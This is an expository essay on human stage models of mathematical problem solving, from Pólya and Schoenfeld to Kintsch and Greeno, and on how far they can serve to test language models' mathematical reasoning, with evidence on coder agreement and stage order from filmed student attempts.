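# Human models of mathematical problem solving as tests of machine reasoning

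## What a stage model is and why machines are tested with one

A stage model of mathematical problem solving divides the work of solving a problem into named parts. The best known comes from the mathematician George Pólya, whose book *How to Solve It* (1945) lists four stages: understand the problem, devise a plan, carry out the plan, and look back at the solution. Psychologists and mathematics educators have since produced many others, largely for teaching. Since 2025, researchers have also applied these models to computer programs that do mathematics. Some use the stages to sort a program's written work into kinds of activity. Others use them to design extra questions that the program must answer to get credit for mastering a problem.

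### Problems and exercises

"Problem" has a narrower meaning in this literature than in a school textbook. Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician turned education researcher whose work recurs throughout the field, defines problem solving as trying to reach an outcome without knowing a method for reaching it. A task with a known method is a routine exercise, however long or difficult it is. Schoenfeld (2013), in *Reflections on Problem Solving Theory and Practice*, gives the example of solving 100 linear equations in 100 unknowns by hand. This would be very slow and painful, but it would not be a problem for Schoenfeld, who knows how to do it.

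By this standard, most of the problems that schools set are exercises. Schoenfeld (1992), in *Learning to Think Mathematically*, reproduces part of an 1897 arithmetic book that includes an exercise on the cost of ploughing 32 acres at $3.75 an acre. The book explains that $3.75 is three-eighths of $10, so the cost is three-eighths of $320, which is $120. The pupil then applies the same trick to sheep at $6.25 a head and flour at $3.75 a barrel. When a later question moves the decimal point (a porter earns $37.50 a month), the book prints a hint. Schoenfeld places at the other extreme the "big" problems that stay open for decades, such as the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In Schoenfeld's view, such problems differ only in scale from the ones mathematicians work on every day.

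Whether a task is a problem therefore depends on who is solving it. The ploughing question is a problem for a child who has never seen the trick and an exercise for one who saw it yesterday. A teacher usually knows which children have seen it, but someone testing a machine usually doesn't know what the machine has seen. It has trained on more text than any person could read, and that text may have included the method or even the question itself. A set of questions that are problems for students may therefore be exercises for the machine.

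### Stages and episodes

A stage is a part of problem solving named by a theory, while an episode is a stretch in the record of somebody's actual attempt that a coder has marked off and labelled. For example, if a video shows a student spending two minutes deciding to draw a diagram and look for similar triangles, an observer who labels those two minutes "planning" has coded an episode. The two are easy to confuse because researchers often use the same words for both, and some say "phase" where others say "stage". But a theory can name a stage that hardly any attempt contains. Pólya's fourth stage is looking back, for example, and we can only tell whether a given student did this by checking the record of the attempt.

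A normative model is meant to show how problem solving should go, while a descriptive model is meant to show how it does go, including wrong turns and doubling back. In *A descriptive phase model of problem-solving processes*, Rott, Specht and Knipping class Pólya's model as normative. Pólya based it on observation and his own experience as a working mathematician, and arranged its four stages in a straight line. The model is reasonable advice for students, but using it to test machines takes more care. Before marking a machine down for skipping a stage, a tester should know how often competent people skip it.

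### Control, metacognition and thinking aloud

Control is Schoenfeld's word for the decisions a solver makes about what to try, what to continue and what to drop. Schoenfeld had more than a hundred videotapes of high-school and college students working on unfamiliar problems. In roughly sixty percent of the attempts, the students read the question, quickly picked a direction and stuck to it. One pair pursued a single approach for the full twenty minutes and couldn't tell an interviewer how it would have helped. Schoenfeld contrasts them with a mathematician who spent more than half the time making sense of a difficult two-part problem, regularly commented on how the work was going, and abandoned leads that went nowhere. The mathematician solved the problem despite starting with fewer of the necessary facts and procedures at hand than most of the students. These are single examples, though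 Schoenfeld presents both as fairly typical.

Control is one part of metacognition, which means thinking about one's own thinking. Schoenfeld rightly complains that the term has "multiple and almost disjoint meanings". It covers knowledge about one's own mind, such as a student's knowledge that she forgets formulas, which she may never act on. It also covers regulating what one does, as when a student notices halfway down the page that the problem is harder than it looked and goes back to read it again.

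None of this is visible from outside, so researchers ask people to talk while they work and record what they say as a think-aloud protocol. Psychologists long regarded such talk as little better than introspection, useful for getting ideas but worthless for checking them. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that it is as legitimate a form of data as reaction times or eye movements. They held that people thinking aloud voice what is already in short-term memory, so talking need not disturb their thinking. Reports become unreliable when the experimenter asks about something the person never attended to, such as the reasons behind a habit, because the person then works out a plausible answer instead of remembering a true one. This risk is greater for questions asked after the task, especially general ones like "How did you do these tasks?"

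Ericsson and Simon did not ask readers to take what subjects said at face value. If a subject agrees, when asked, that she used subgoals (intermediate results to aim for), that is weak evidence, because she could say so without recalling what she did. If she immediately names a particular subgoal, and it fits the problem and everything else she did, her answer is hard to explain unless she had that subgoal in mind.

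### Machines that write out their working

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by producing text piece by piece. A reasoning model is a language model further trained to write out long intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 as the leading early examples, and notes that o1's accuracy rises steadily as it gets more time to "think".

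Traces can read like a student talking. R1's include remarks such as "But wait, hold on." They are also much more detailed than most human protocols. Li and colleagues had people label 38 of R1's responses to questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, and the responses contained 3,087 sentences, or about eighty per question. Ericsson and Simon defended think-aloud protocols with a theory of human short-term memory, but a similar tone is not enough to show that the theory applies to a machine. Whether a trace reports what actually produced the answer, which researchers call its faithfulness, is a separate question.

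Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model's score is usually the percentage it answers correctly. Three benchmarks are relevant here.

- GSM8K contains grade-school word problems.
- MATH contains problems at the level of high-school competitions.
- Omni-MATH contains olympiad problems, the hardest that school-age competitors meet.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation of Intelligence*, give a typical word problem. Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting, and yesterday she babysat for 50 minutes. How much did she earn? Her rate is 20 cents a minute, so she earned $10. Even here the solver has to supply a fact the question leaves out, that an hour has 60 minutes.

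### How good machines are at mathematics in late 2026

Language models have been able to solve most school mathematics problems for some time. *CogMath* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured GPT-4, an OpenAI model first released in 2023, at 95.4% on GSM8K and 75.8% on MATH. It also cites a score above 70% for o1 on the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, which would put o1 around the level of the top 500 in the country. Both models are now old, and GSM8K can do little to distinguish their successors when a 2023 model already misses fewer than one question in twenty.

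Research mathematics has changed more strikingly. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude, as the publication Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026). One of Schoenfeld's "big" problems has therefore been solved, and a machine did a large part of the work.

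The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) the day after its release, before anyone could have read it all. To certify it without reading it, they needed to know that the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, really is the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. They also needed to know that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. Two independent tools compared the statements, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) had reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day of release that all 175,187 modules compiled without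 error.

That settles the proof's correctness about as firmly as anything in mathematics is settled, but it doesn't explain how the proof works in the sense mathematicians care about. The Lean and Mathlib communities end their statement by looking forward to work that will help explain the proof's new ideas.

### What a test built on human stages could add

Even if correct answers are plentiful and a computer can sometimes certify them, there are reasons to test machines with Pólya's stage model. One reason is that a correct answer to a known question is poor evidence that a model will get the next one right. Benchmark questions circulate and models train on text from many sources, so a model may produce the right number because its training data included the question or one very like it. Another reason is that a wrong answer alone doesn't show why the solver failed. Schoenfeld traced people's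 failures to four sources: what they know, which strategies they use, how well they monitor themselves, and what they believe about mathematics. For example, students who had only worked short exercises came to believe that every problem can be solved within five minutes, and gave up on ones they might have solved. Two students can give the same wrong answer for different reasons and need different help, and the same could be true of two machines.

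There is an obvious reply. If the worry is that success won't carry over to new questions, then set new questions, lots of them, and count. No theory of human thinking is needed for that. I take this to be a serious objection to the whole enterprise, 

and a stage model earns its place only if it leads a tester to better questions, or to better explanations of failure, than a fresh supply of ordinary problems would.

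Researchers have tried to test machine reasoning with stage models in two ways. One is to label the steps in a model's written reasoning, or trace. Li and colleagues sorted the sentences in R1's traces into categories adapted from Schoenfeld, and *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) extended the comparison across models. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) used such labels to check that a model trained to reason more briefly still divided its effort in much the same way. The other way is to question the model about variants of a problem, such as versions with new numbers or a missing condition. Liu and colleagues ask nine such questions about each problem and count the problem as mastered only if the model answers all nine correctly. By this criterion, GPT-4's score on GSM8K drops from 95.4% to 67.1%.

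The score alone cannot show whether that drop reveals a weakness in GPT-4 or a quirk of the test. The answer depends partly on whether the stages describe how people solve problems. If students and mathematicians do not work through anything like comprehension, solution and review, then human problem solving gives no reason to divide a test into those three parts.

The stages also have to be observable in a machine. When researchers use traces, coders must agree on the labels, and the text must be somewhat related to the process that produced the answer. When they use variants, each changed question must test the intended stage. A model that fails a question with a missing condition may have misread it, or may have treated the omission as a mistake and supplied the condition itself.

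The hardest requirement is that passing must mean the same thing for a person and a machine. Testers call the general issue validity, which is how far the evidence supports the meaning they give to a result. Solving Schoenfeld's 100 equations without a mistake is evidence of patience and great care when a student does it by hand, but not when a computer does it in a fraction of a second.

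## Choosing a human model: what the main theories say

People have built models of problem solving for different purposes. Pólya wanted to help students who were stuck. Schoenfeld wanted to explain why attempts succeed or fail, and the psychologists Walter Kintsch and James Greeno wanted to explain how a child gets from the words of an arithmetic question to the right calculation. A tester can use any of these models, but a model's purpose matters at least as much as how many stages it has.

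### Pólya's advice to solvers

Pólya wrote *How to Solve It* mainly for teachers and students, and it opens with a two-page checklist made up mostly of questions. To understand a problem, the student asks what the unknown is, what the data are, what condition links them, and whether that condition is enough to determine the unknown. To devise a plan, she asks whether she knows a related problem or could solve a simpler one first. Carrying out the plan mostly takes patience, since she only has to check that each detail fits. When she looks back, she checks the result, asks whether she used all the data, looks for another route, and considers what other problems the same method would solve.

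Pólya regarded finding the plan as the main achievement and warned that the way to it "may be long and tortuous". The four steps come in a fixed order, but he expected solvers to change their view of the problem as they worked. The longest part of the book is a dictionary of heuristics, which are rules of thumb, such as drawing a figure or working backwards, for making progress when the solver has no method.

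Pólya also thought teachers should help by asking questions that students can learn to ask themselves, such as "Do you know a related problem?" He considered "Could you apply the theorem of Pythagoras?" a bad question because the student can't see how the teacher thought of it. Similarly, if a test question for a machine names the theorem to use, the tester has already done much of the planning, and a correct answer mainly shows that the machine can carry out that plan.

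The four steps ring true to other mathematicians, but that doesn't show that they work as instructions. Schoenfeld's 1992 review cites studies from 1967 and 1973 in which students learned heuristics but did not transfer them to new areas. The trouble, in Schoenfeld's view, is that each of Pólya's heuristics is a label for a whole family of strategies. "Examine special cases" sounds like one piece of advice, but it means something different in each of these problems:

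- Find a formula for 1/2! + 2/3! + 3/4! + … + n/(n+1)!. The useful cases are n = 1, 2 and 3, which give 1/2, 5/6 and 23/24. The pattern suggests 1 − 1/(n+1)!, which the solver can then prove.
- Write the coefficients of a polynomial in reverse order. How do the roots of the new polynomial compare with the old ones? Going through n = 1, 2, 3 can waste a lot of time here. It is better to pick a polynomial that factors easily, such as (2x + 1)(x + 4)(3x − 2). Its roots are −1/2, −4 and 2/3, and the roots of its reverse are −2, −1/4 and 3/2, so each root has turned into its reciprocal.
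- Start with any two numbers and let each later term be the average of the two before it. Does the sequence converge, and to what? Starting from 0 and 1 gives 0, 1, 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 and so on, closing in on 2/3, and the general answer is not far off.

Schoenfeld found that students can learn these narrower strategies. "Devise a plan" therefore covers many separate skills. A machine that plans well for problems about series may not do so for polynomials, so a single planning question tests only one of those skills.

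### Schoenfeld's four causes and six activities

In *Mathematical Problem Solving*, Schoenfeld (1985) traced success and failure to four sources: resources, heuristics, control and belief systems. Resources are the facts and procedures a person has available.

TECFA's *Mathematical Problem Solving (A. Schoenfeld)*, a summary page at the University of Geneva, illustrates the four categories with a geometry problem about constructing a circle. Knowing how to draw a perpendicular from a given point to the circle's centre, and why that helps, is a resource. Drawing a diagram is a heuristic. Deciding to get out the compass and build the figure is control. The student may also believe that the way to solve such problems is to draw them accurately, when deduction would work better.

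Schoenfeld claimed that these four categories are necessary and sufficient for explaining why an attempt succeeds or fails. He later explained that they are necessary because an analyst who ignores one of them may miss the cause, and he could easily produce cases in which each was the main cause. He conjectured that they are also sufficient, meaning that the root cause always lies among the four. The 1992 review lists a fifth category, practices, which covers the habits people pick up from a mathematical community.

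Schoenfeld also came to describe the 1985 account as a framework and not a theory. An analyst can use it to decide where to look, but not to explain why a solver chose one option over another at a particular moment. The evidence came from laboratory sessions in which one or two people worked briefly on a problem Schoenfeld had picked. In a 2010 book, *How We Think*, Schoenfeld tried to improve on this account by modelling people's decisions from their goals, their resources and their "orientations", a broader term than beliefs that also covers values and tastes. In this model, people follow familiar routines where they can and weigh up the options when something unexpected happens. Heuristics now count as part of a person's knowledge, and control as part of how they make decisions. A tester who adopts "Schoenfeld's categories" should therefore say whether they mean the 1985 or the 2010 version.

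These categories are not stages, because a student draws on her resources throughout an attempt and has her beliefs before she sees the problem. Schoenfeld describes the course of an attempt with a separate list of six activities: read, analyze, explore, plan, implement and verify. A solver who is analyzing stays close to the question and tries to make sense of it, while one who is exploring searches more widely for anything that might help. Schoenfeld plots the activities against time and uses small triangles to mark where the solver comments on how the work is going. Control appears in the plot as moves between activities and as these comments, rather than as a separate row.

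This account also began as a teaching tool. Rott and colleagues class it as normative and credit Schoenfeld with making the heuristic search a separate stage. Some researchers now also use the six labels to describe what students or machines actually do.

### From words to quantities

Mayer and Hegarty begin a chapter on understanding mathematical problems by noting that nearly all American 17-year-olds could do basic arithmetic in a 1986 national assessment, yet students tended to do badly on tests of problem solving. Since the students could calculate, their difficulty probably arises at an earlier step.

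Richard Mayer, an educational psychologist, divides mathematical problem solving into four parts. In translation, the solver turns each sentence into a statement about quantities. In integration, the solver combines the statements into one picture of the problem. Planning and monitoring means choosing the steps and keeping track of them, and execution is the calculation itself. In the question about Weng, who babysat for 50 minutes at $12 an hour, translation includes supplying the fact that an hour has 60 minutes. Integration means seeing that her pay is a rate multiplied by a time, with both in the same unit. The plan is to find her pay per minute and multiply it by 50, and execution gives $0.20 × 50 = $10.

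Mayer's model has no separate step for looking back after finding the answer. It also fits exercises better than problems in the strict sense. Schoenfeld notes that Mayer, in a 1985 chapter, used "problem solving" to mean the ability to do end-of-chapter textbook exercises.

Kintsch and Greeno's 1985 theory covers what Mayer calls translation and integration in much more detail. *Comprehending Word Arithmetic Problems* (Kintsch, 1983) had given a short first version, and *Understanding and solving arithmetic word problems* (Fletcher, 1985) turned the theory into WORDPRO, a computer program that simulates third-grade children. Researchers can use the program to follow the theory one rule at a time.

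According to the theory, a reader builds two representations in parallel. The text base holds the meaning of the sentences, as in ordinary reading, while the problem model keeps only what the arithmetic needs. A reader of a story might wonder why one boy gave marbles to another, but Kintsch remarks that such curiosity would be out of place in an arithmetic lesson. Both representations rely on a set schema, which has slots for what the objects are, how many there are, and what distinguishes this set from others, such as its owner and the time.

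Suppose Joe had three marbles, Tom then gave him five, and the question is how many Joe has now. WORDPRO goes through it like this:

1. It takes in the first sentence as a handful of propositions, which are minimal statements such as "X is Joe" and "X has three marbles". From these it fills in a first set: marbles, three, owner Joe, in the past.
2. In the second sentence, "gave" leads it to create a set of five marbles, also belonging to Joe but later. Because the two sets have the same owner, another rule opens a transfer schema, a larger form with blanks for a start set, a transferred set and a result set. The two sets go into their blanks, and the program posts a request for a result set owned by Joe.
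3. Before the third sentence it clears its short-term memory, which can carry over only one to three items. The transfer schema and the request survive.
4. "How many marbles" creates a third set whose quantity is marked as the goal. The rest of the sentence adds that Joe is the owner and that the time is the present. This set matches the request, so it goes into the last blank.
5. The transfer schema is now complete, with a known start, a known transfer and an unknown result. That combination triggers a counting rule. The program puts three imaginary blocks into memory, adds five more and counts eight.

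The whole process takes 15 rules. It takes 20 if the starting quantity is unknown, as when Ed had some fish, received eight from Alan and ended up with thirteen. WORDPRO cannot directly solve a transfer with an unknown start, so it first recasts the story as a whole of thirteen with two parts, one of them eight. Fletcher assumes that each rule, recasting and search of long-term memory takes effort, which yields predictions about which questions children will answer slowly and often get wrong.

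Kintsch names three sources of difficulty: lacking the schemas and the arithmetic, being unable to apply them to a text, and wording that overloads short-term memory. A language model receives the whole question at once, so there is no obvious reason for wording that strains a child's memory to affect the model in the same way.

Two details of the theory are useful for designing variants. First, if the text mentions that Tom's marbles are blue, the colour enters the text base but leaves the problem model unchanged, so it should not confuse a solver who understands the question in this sense. Second, to work out how many marbles Joe and Tom have altogether if Joe has three and Tom has five, the reader has to treat the two sets as parts of the total. Kintsch points out that only the conventions of word problems justify this step, since logic doesn't require it. Competent readers therefore already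 fill gaps in such questions, which makes it less clear what they should do when a tester creates a gap on purpose.

Fletcher's program solves all 14 types of question it was built for. That shows the theory is sufficient to produce the answers, but children might produce them in some other way. The program also starts from propositions that a person has prepared, so it doesn't process English text. *Semantic congruence in arithmetic* (2023) lists the schema model and a rival, the situation model, as the two most prominent explanations of why questions that need the same operation can differ so much in difficulty. In the situation model, roughly, the reader imagines the events described and works from those, without needing a ready-made schema to fill in.

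### Search, revision and sleeping on it

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of artificial intelligence, described problem solving as finding a path from a starting state to a goal state, with no fixed stages. Each step on the path is a permitted move that turns one state into another. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the solver moves discs of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs there are 27 possible arrangements, and moving the whole stack from one peg to another takes at least seven moves. Nobody could examine every path in a large problem, so people use heuristics to pick promising moves. For instance, they may compare the current state with the goal and choose a move that reduces the difference.

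Newell and Simon tested such ideas by writing programs, including the General Problem Solver, that produced problem-solving behaviour by methods anyone could inspect. Schoenfeld reports that, for one study, Newell and Simon watched students manipulate formulas in symbolic logic and excluded anyone who knew what the symbols meant, because the programs would work without those meanings. A model built this way can describe the steps someone takes to solve a problem, but it explains little about how she comes to understand it.

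Later work cast doubt on fixed stages in planning as well. In a 1979 study, Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth gave people a map of a town and more errands than they could finish in a day. The participants' planning was largely opportunistic. A small decision about one errand could lead them to notice a constraint on later ones or consider replacing the overall plan.

In a 2003 chapter on what they call a models and modeling perspective, Richard Lesh and Helen Doerr treat interpreting the situation as the central part of problem solving. They use "model" to mean a system that describes or explains something for a purpose. The solver maps the situation into such a system, works out consequences inside it, and compares them with the situation. The first description is usually inadequate, so she revises it and repeats the process.

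Schoenfeld quotes an estimate by the applied mathematician Henry Pollak that shows what one round can look like. Pollak wanted to know how many tall saguaro cacti there are in Arizona. They seem to stand about 50 feet apart, which makes about 100 to a mile and 10,000 to a square mile. They grow in a region of at least 50 by 200 miles, or 10,000 square miles, so there should be around 100 million. If a botanist objected that the cacti are much sparser on some kinds of ground, Pollak would need a different description of the desert, though his multiplication would still be correct.

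Sole, in *A Primer for Mathematical Modeling*, makes the general point that a modeller may have to revise or reject an answer that is mathematically correct. In a well-known example from Schoenfeld, students in a national assessment had to work out how many buses a group needed. The correct answer was 32, but the most common answer among students who did the division correctly was "31 remainder 12". They had finished the arithmetic without relating the result back to the problem.

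Lesh also disagreed with Pólya's tradition. According to MathEd.net's summary, *Lesh & Zawojewski (2007)*, he and Judith Zawojewski held that attempts to find and teach strategies that work everywhere had fallen short.

Graham Wallas's *The Art of Thought* (1926) describes an older scheme, which builds on the mathematician Henri Poincaré's recollections of discovery. The solver works intensively on the problem, leaves it alone for a while (incubation), has a sudden idea (illumination), and verifies it. The evidence for this scheme is weak because it is introspective. But a twenty-minute recording can't test the scheme either, since it would miss an idea that comes on a walk three days later. The absence of incubation from models based on short sessions is therefore little evidence that it doesn't happen.

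### Where the models line up

The following table puts the accounts side by side. The columns come closest to Pólya's division, so it flatters Pólya a little.

| Account | Getting the problem clear | Finding a way | Carrying it out | Reviewing | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pólya | Understand | Devise a plan | Carry out the plan | Look back: check the result, then ask what else the method solves | Straight line, with room for second thoughts |
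| Schoenfeld | Read, analyze | Explore, plan | Implement | Verify | Movement back and forth |
| Mayer | Translate, integrate | Plan and monitor | Execute | No separate part | Roughly as listed |
| Kintsch and Greeno | Build text base and problem model | A completed schema selects the operation | Count or calculate | None | Sentence by sentence, with returns to earlier material |
| Lesh and Doerr | Describe the situation | Part of describing it | Work out consequences | Compare with the situation | Repeated cycles |
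| Newell and Simon | Take the states and moves as given | Search | Part of the search | Test whether the goal is reached | None fixed |
| Wallas | Saturation | Incubation, illumination | No separate part | Verification | Straight line |

One disagreement is whether exploring differs from planning. Pólya treats the search for an idea as part of devising a plan, as do Carlson and Bloom, who studied mathematicians, but Schoenfeld separates the two. If a machine writes "let me try a few small values and see what happens", a coder using Pólya's steps will label it planning and one using Schoenfeld's activities will label it exploring, so they could report very different amounts of planning in the same trace. In Rott and colleagues' comparison of thirteen models, Mason, Burton and Stacey merge planning with carrying out the plan, while Collet merges understanding with planning.

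The disagreement about the order of stages affects how to interpret a return to an earlier one. If Pólya's stages are taken as a strict sequence, a solver who rereads the question after ten minutes of algebra failed to understand it at the start. Schoenfeld would often count the same behaviour as good control, and Lesh and Doerr see it as a normal part of problem solving. A tester who penalizes a reasoning model for going back is therefore adopting the strict interpretation of Pólya over the other two views.

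The term "review" covers two different activities. Verifying means finding out whether the answer is right. Looking back, in Pólya's sense, also means finding out what else the solution is useful for. A solver can confirm that her answer satisfies the equation without learning anything she can use on other problems, and she can learn a useful method from a solution that contains an arithmetic slip. Schoenfeld's "verify" covers only checking, so a score for "review" means little unless the tester says which activity it measures.

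### The origin of the three-stage scheme

The test of mastery by Liu and colleagues uses another division, grouping its nine questions under problem comprehension, problem solving and solution summarization. They say psychological research has found these three stages in human mathematical reasoning, and cite a book by Schoenfeld, the chapter by Lesh and Doerr, and an article in *Science*. None of these works divides problem solving this way.

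They date Schoenfeld's *Mathematical Problem Solving* to 2014, but it first came out in 1985. Its framework consists of resources, heuristics, control and beliefs, which are not stages. One could force Schoenfeld's six activities into three stages by calling reading and analysis "comprehension", grouping exploring, planning and implementing as "solving", and leaving verifying as the third. But that would erase the distinction between exploring and implementing, which is one of the main things the list adds to Pólya. Verifying a solution is also different from summarizing it.

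Lesh and Doerr's model comes a little closer to Liu and colleagues' scheme, in which the solver finishes comprehending the problem before starting to solve it. In each round of Lesh and Doerr's cycle, the solver describes the situation, which resembles comprehension, and works out what follows, which resembles solving. But she then tests the description and often replaces it, so her comprehension keeps changing until the end.

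In *Sources of Mathematical Thinking*, published in *Science*, Dehaene, Spelke and colleagues (1999) asked whether mathematical intuition depends on language or on visual and spatial representations. They concluded that people acquire exact arithmetic in a form tied to a particular language. Approximate arithmetic doesn't depend on language and draws on areas of both parietal lobes, towards the upper back of the brain, also involved in visual and spatial processing. Elizabeth Spelke told MIT News (1999) that the research was "still at an early point" and might someday shed light on moments of mathematical insight.

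The scheme looks most like Pólya's four steps with the middle two merged. Liu and colleagues cite Pólya for a different claim, that a person who has mastered a problem can still solve it when the numbers change. For the idea that people reflect on their reasoning afterwards, they cite the philosopher John Dewey's *How We Think* and a book on critical thinking skills.

They add that each stage takes the output of the one before as its input. Their own test doesn't measure such a chain, because they pose the questions separately. On the MATH benchmark, all seven models they tested passed the summarization questions more often than the solving questions. GPT-4, for example, passed 69.9% on summarization and 53.2% on solving. This would be strange if a model had to get through the solving questions before reaching the summarization ones. The gap probably arises because there are only two summarization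 questions to pass but three solving questions, including one that changes a mathematical definition, which the models found especially hard.

Each of the nine questions might still be good despite the faulty citation. If a machine gives the original answer after a tester has removed a necessary fact, that is interesting whatever Schoenfeld wrote in 1985. But the faulty citation weakens the diagnosis by stage. Liu and colleagues conclude that weaker models are deficient in comprehension and that stronger ones struggle mainly with problem solving. Without evidence that the questions in each group measure one ability, the stage names only label groups of questions. The result for GPT-4 on MATH therefore shows only that it did worst on a particular group of three questions.

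### Which model for which test

Schoenfeld's six activities are the best starting point for labelling a written trace. Each tends to produce recognizable text, and because exploring has its own label, a tester can see when a model explores before settling on an approach. The tester has to judge the quality of each step separately, because a pointless calculation and a decisive one both count as implementing.

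Kintsch and Greeno's theory suits tests of how a machine reads short arithmetic questions, because it makes testable predictions. A tester can keep the arithmetic the same, change which quantity is unknown, and see whether the errors change with the wording. Mayer's model is less detailed but works better for longer questions. With it, a tester can ask separately for the missing fact, the relation between the quantities, the plan and the calculation. Tests based on either will reveal little about a machine that already answers nearly all such questions correctly.

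Schoenfeld's four causes suggest ways to test why a model failed. If a model fails on a geometry problem, the tester can supply a theorem and ask again. If the model then succeeds, it may not have learned the theorem, or it may have learned it but not used it. In the second case, the hint gave away the plan, as Pólya's bad question about Pythagoras does. Asking the model to state the theorem before giving the hint helps to distinguish the two cases. Beliefs are harder to apply to models. Liu and colleagues suspect that models treat unsolvable questions as solvable because nearly all the questions in their training data had solutions. Students pick up beliefs from their exercises in a similar way, but calling the model's tendency a belief adds nothing a tester could check.

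Newell and Simon's search suits formal proof. In a language such as Lean, the state can be the list of statements still to prove, and each proof step changes that list, so a tester can count dead ends without interpreting any prose. The tester needs a separate test to check whether the machine understood the original question. Lesh and Doerr's cycles suit open-ended work, where the tester can accept a first answer, reveal a new fact, and see whether the machine changes its description of the situation or only adjusts the number.

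Pólya's checklist is still the most useful source of questions for a test of mastery. Asking whether the condition determines the unknown leads to variants with a missing condition, and asking what else the method would solve leads to new problems of the same kind. But the checklist doesn't help set the pass mark. A rule that a machine must answer every question correctly needs its own justification, starting with an estimate of how often people who have clearly mastered a problem would pass.

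## Whether the stages are real in people

Researchers sometimes call a stage model "validated", and it is natural to take this to mean that people really do go through its stages. But the word can stand for at least four different claims:

- Observers agree about the stages. Two people who watch the same attempt separately will divide it in about the same places and give the parts the same labels.
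- The stages come in the stated order.
- Each stage has its own causes, so some change to the problem will lengthen one stage and leave the others much as they were.
- Each stage draws on a separate ability, so a person can be good at planning and poor at checking.

One of these can be true while another is false. Two people watching a cook would easily agree about when she is chopping and when she is stirring, even if she switches back and forth. More carrots would mean more chopping but not more stirring, so the two activities have separate causes. But if cooks who chop well nearly always stir well too, chopping and stirring are not separate abilities. A tester who scores a machine on "comprehension", "solving" and "review" relies mostly on the claims about causes and abilities, but much of the research that follows people through whole problems is about agreement and order.

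### Agreement between observers

Some of the fullest evidence on agreement comes from a geometry course for about 250 future teachers at a university in northern Germany. Researchers filmed groups of three or four students working on five problems, for about 45 minutes each, with minimal help from tutors. Some groups used pencil and paper, and others used software that lets students drag a figure around the screen. This produced 33 attempts at real problems and 25 hours of video.

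In one problem, the students had to place a house inside an equilateral triangle so that its distances to the three sides had the smallest possible sum. Every point gives the same sum. Joining the point to the three corners cuts the triangle into three smaller ones, each with one of the equal sides as its base and one of the distances as its height. Their areas add up to the area of the whole, so the three distances add up to the triangle's height.

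One group discussed the question for two and a half minutes, then spent five minutes drawing triangles and measuring. They stopped to ask what the distance to a side means, then measured for another 16 minutes. Because their drawings were slightly inaccurate, they decided that points on the angle bisectors were best, but realised they couldn't say why.

The coders labeled each episode with one of Schoenfeld's six activities. Working independently, they reached more than 70% agreement on where one episode ended and the next began, and more than 85% on each episode's label. They then resolved their disagreements together. These figures are decent, though simple percentages include matches that happen by chance.

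The coders had trouble with two pairs of labels. Students often carry out a plan without announcing it, so the coders sometimes had to label planning and implementing as a single episode. They also found it hard at first to tell analyzing from exploring, and needed a more detailed manual. The second problem matters more for a test with three stages, because analyzing belongs to comprehension and exploring belongs to solving. The coders were therefore least sure where comprehension ends and solving begins.

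Good agreement between the coders shows that trained people can recognise these activities, but not that the list is the right one, since the coders started with Schoenfeld's categories. They did add three of their own, for handling the software, writing up results and chatting about unrelated things. But no second team coded the same videos with a different list, which might have worked just as well.

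The labels are at least correlated with success. Groups that only analyzed and explored, and never planned or verified, failed significantly more often than the rest. But the missing stages may be a result of the failure rather than its cause, since a group that never finds a promising idea has nothing to plan or verify.

### The order of the stages

A third of the 33 attempts broke the order of analyzing, exploring, planning, implementing and verifying, even under a lenient rule that let a group skip any number of stages as long as it never went back. A group that did nothing but explore for 45 minutes would count as following the order, so fewer than two-thirds of the groups must have gone through the whole sequence.

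One group that went back to an earlier stage was looking for the shortest route between two points that touches a given straight line. If the points lie on opposite sides of the line, the answer is the segment joining them, which the group found and checked within five minutes. If they lie on the same side, it helps to reflect one of them in the line and join its image to the other. The group returned to planning for this case, explored for more than 17 minutes, solved it and checked again. Planning again after the first check seems a strange reason to call this a poor attempt.

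The same course included two routine tasks that the lecture had covered. One was to find the point equally far from all three sides of an equilateral triangle. The researchers coded 15 attempts at these tasks, and every one followed the stages in order. None contained any exploring, whereas the 33 attempts at real problems contained 38 episodes of it. In 12 of the 15, the students skipped analyzing the task and went straight to planning or carrying out a method.

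Pólya's linear sequence of stages therefore describes exercises better than problems. If a solver goes from reading a task to answering it without exploring, the task may have been an exercise for that solver, even if the test's writers considered it a problem.

Verifying was rare, with nine episodes across the 33 attempts. This is partly because the coding rule counts only a sizeable stretch of work as an episode, which excludes a quick check of an intermediate result. Also, only nine attempts ended in a correct solution, and many of the other groups may never have had an answer they thought worth checking.

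Students who mostly fail may be a poor guide to how problem solving works, but mathematicians don't go through the stages in a fixed order either. Two researchers watched 12 mathematicians think aloud while working on four tasks. The mathematicians first made sense of the problem, then repeatedly planned, executed and checked. They also went through a smaller cycle in their heads, imagining an approach, playing it out and judging whether it would work, so they did much of their checking before they had a solution. The researchers adjusted their framework to fit these same 12 people, so it still needs to be tested on others, but the observations are hard to reconcile with the idea that checking happens only once, at the end.

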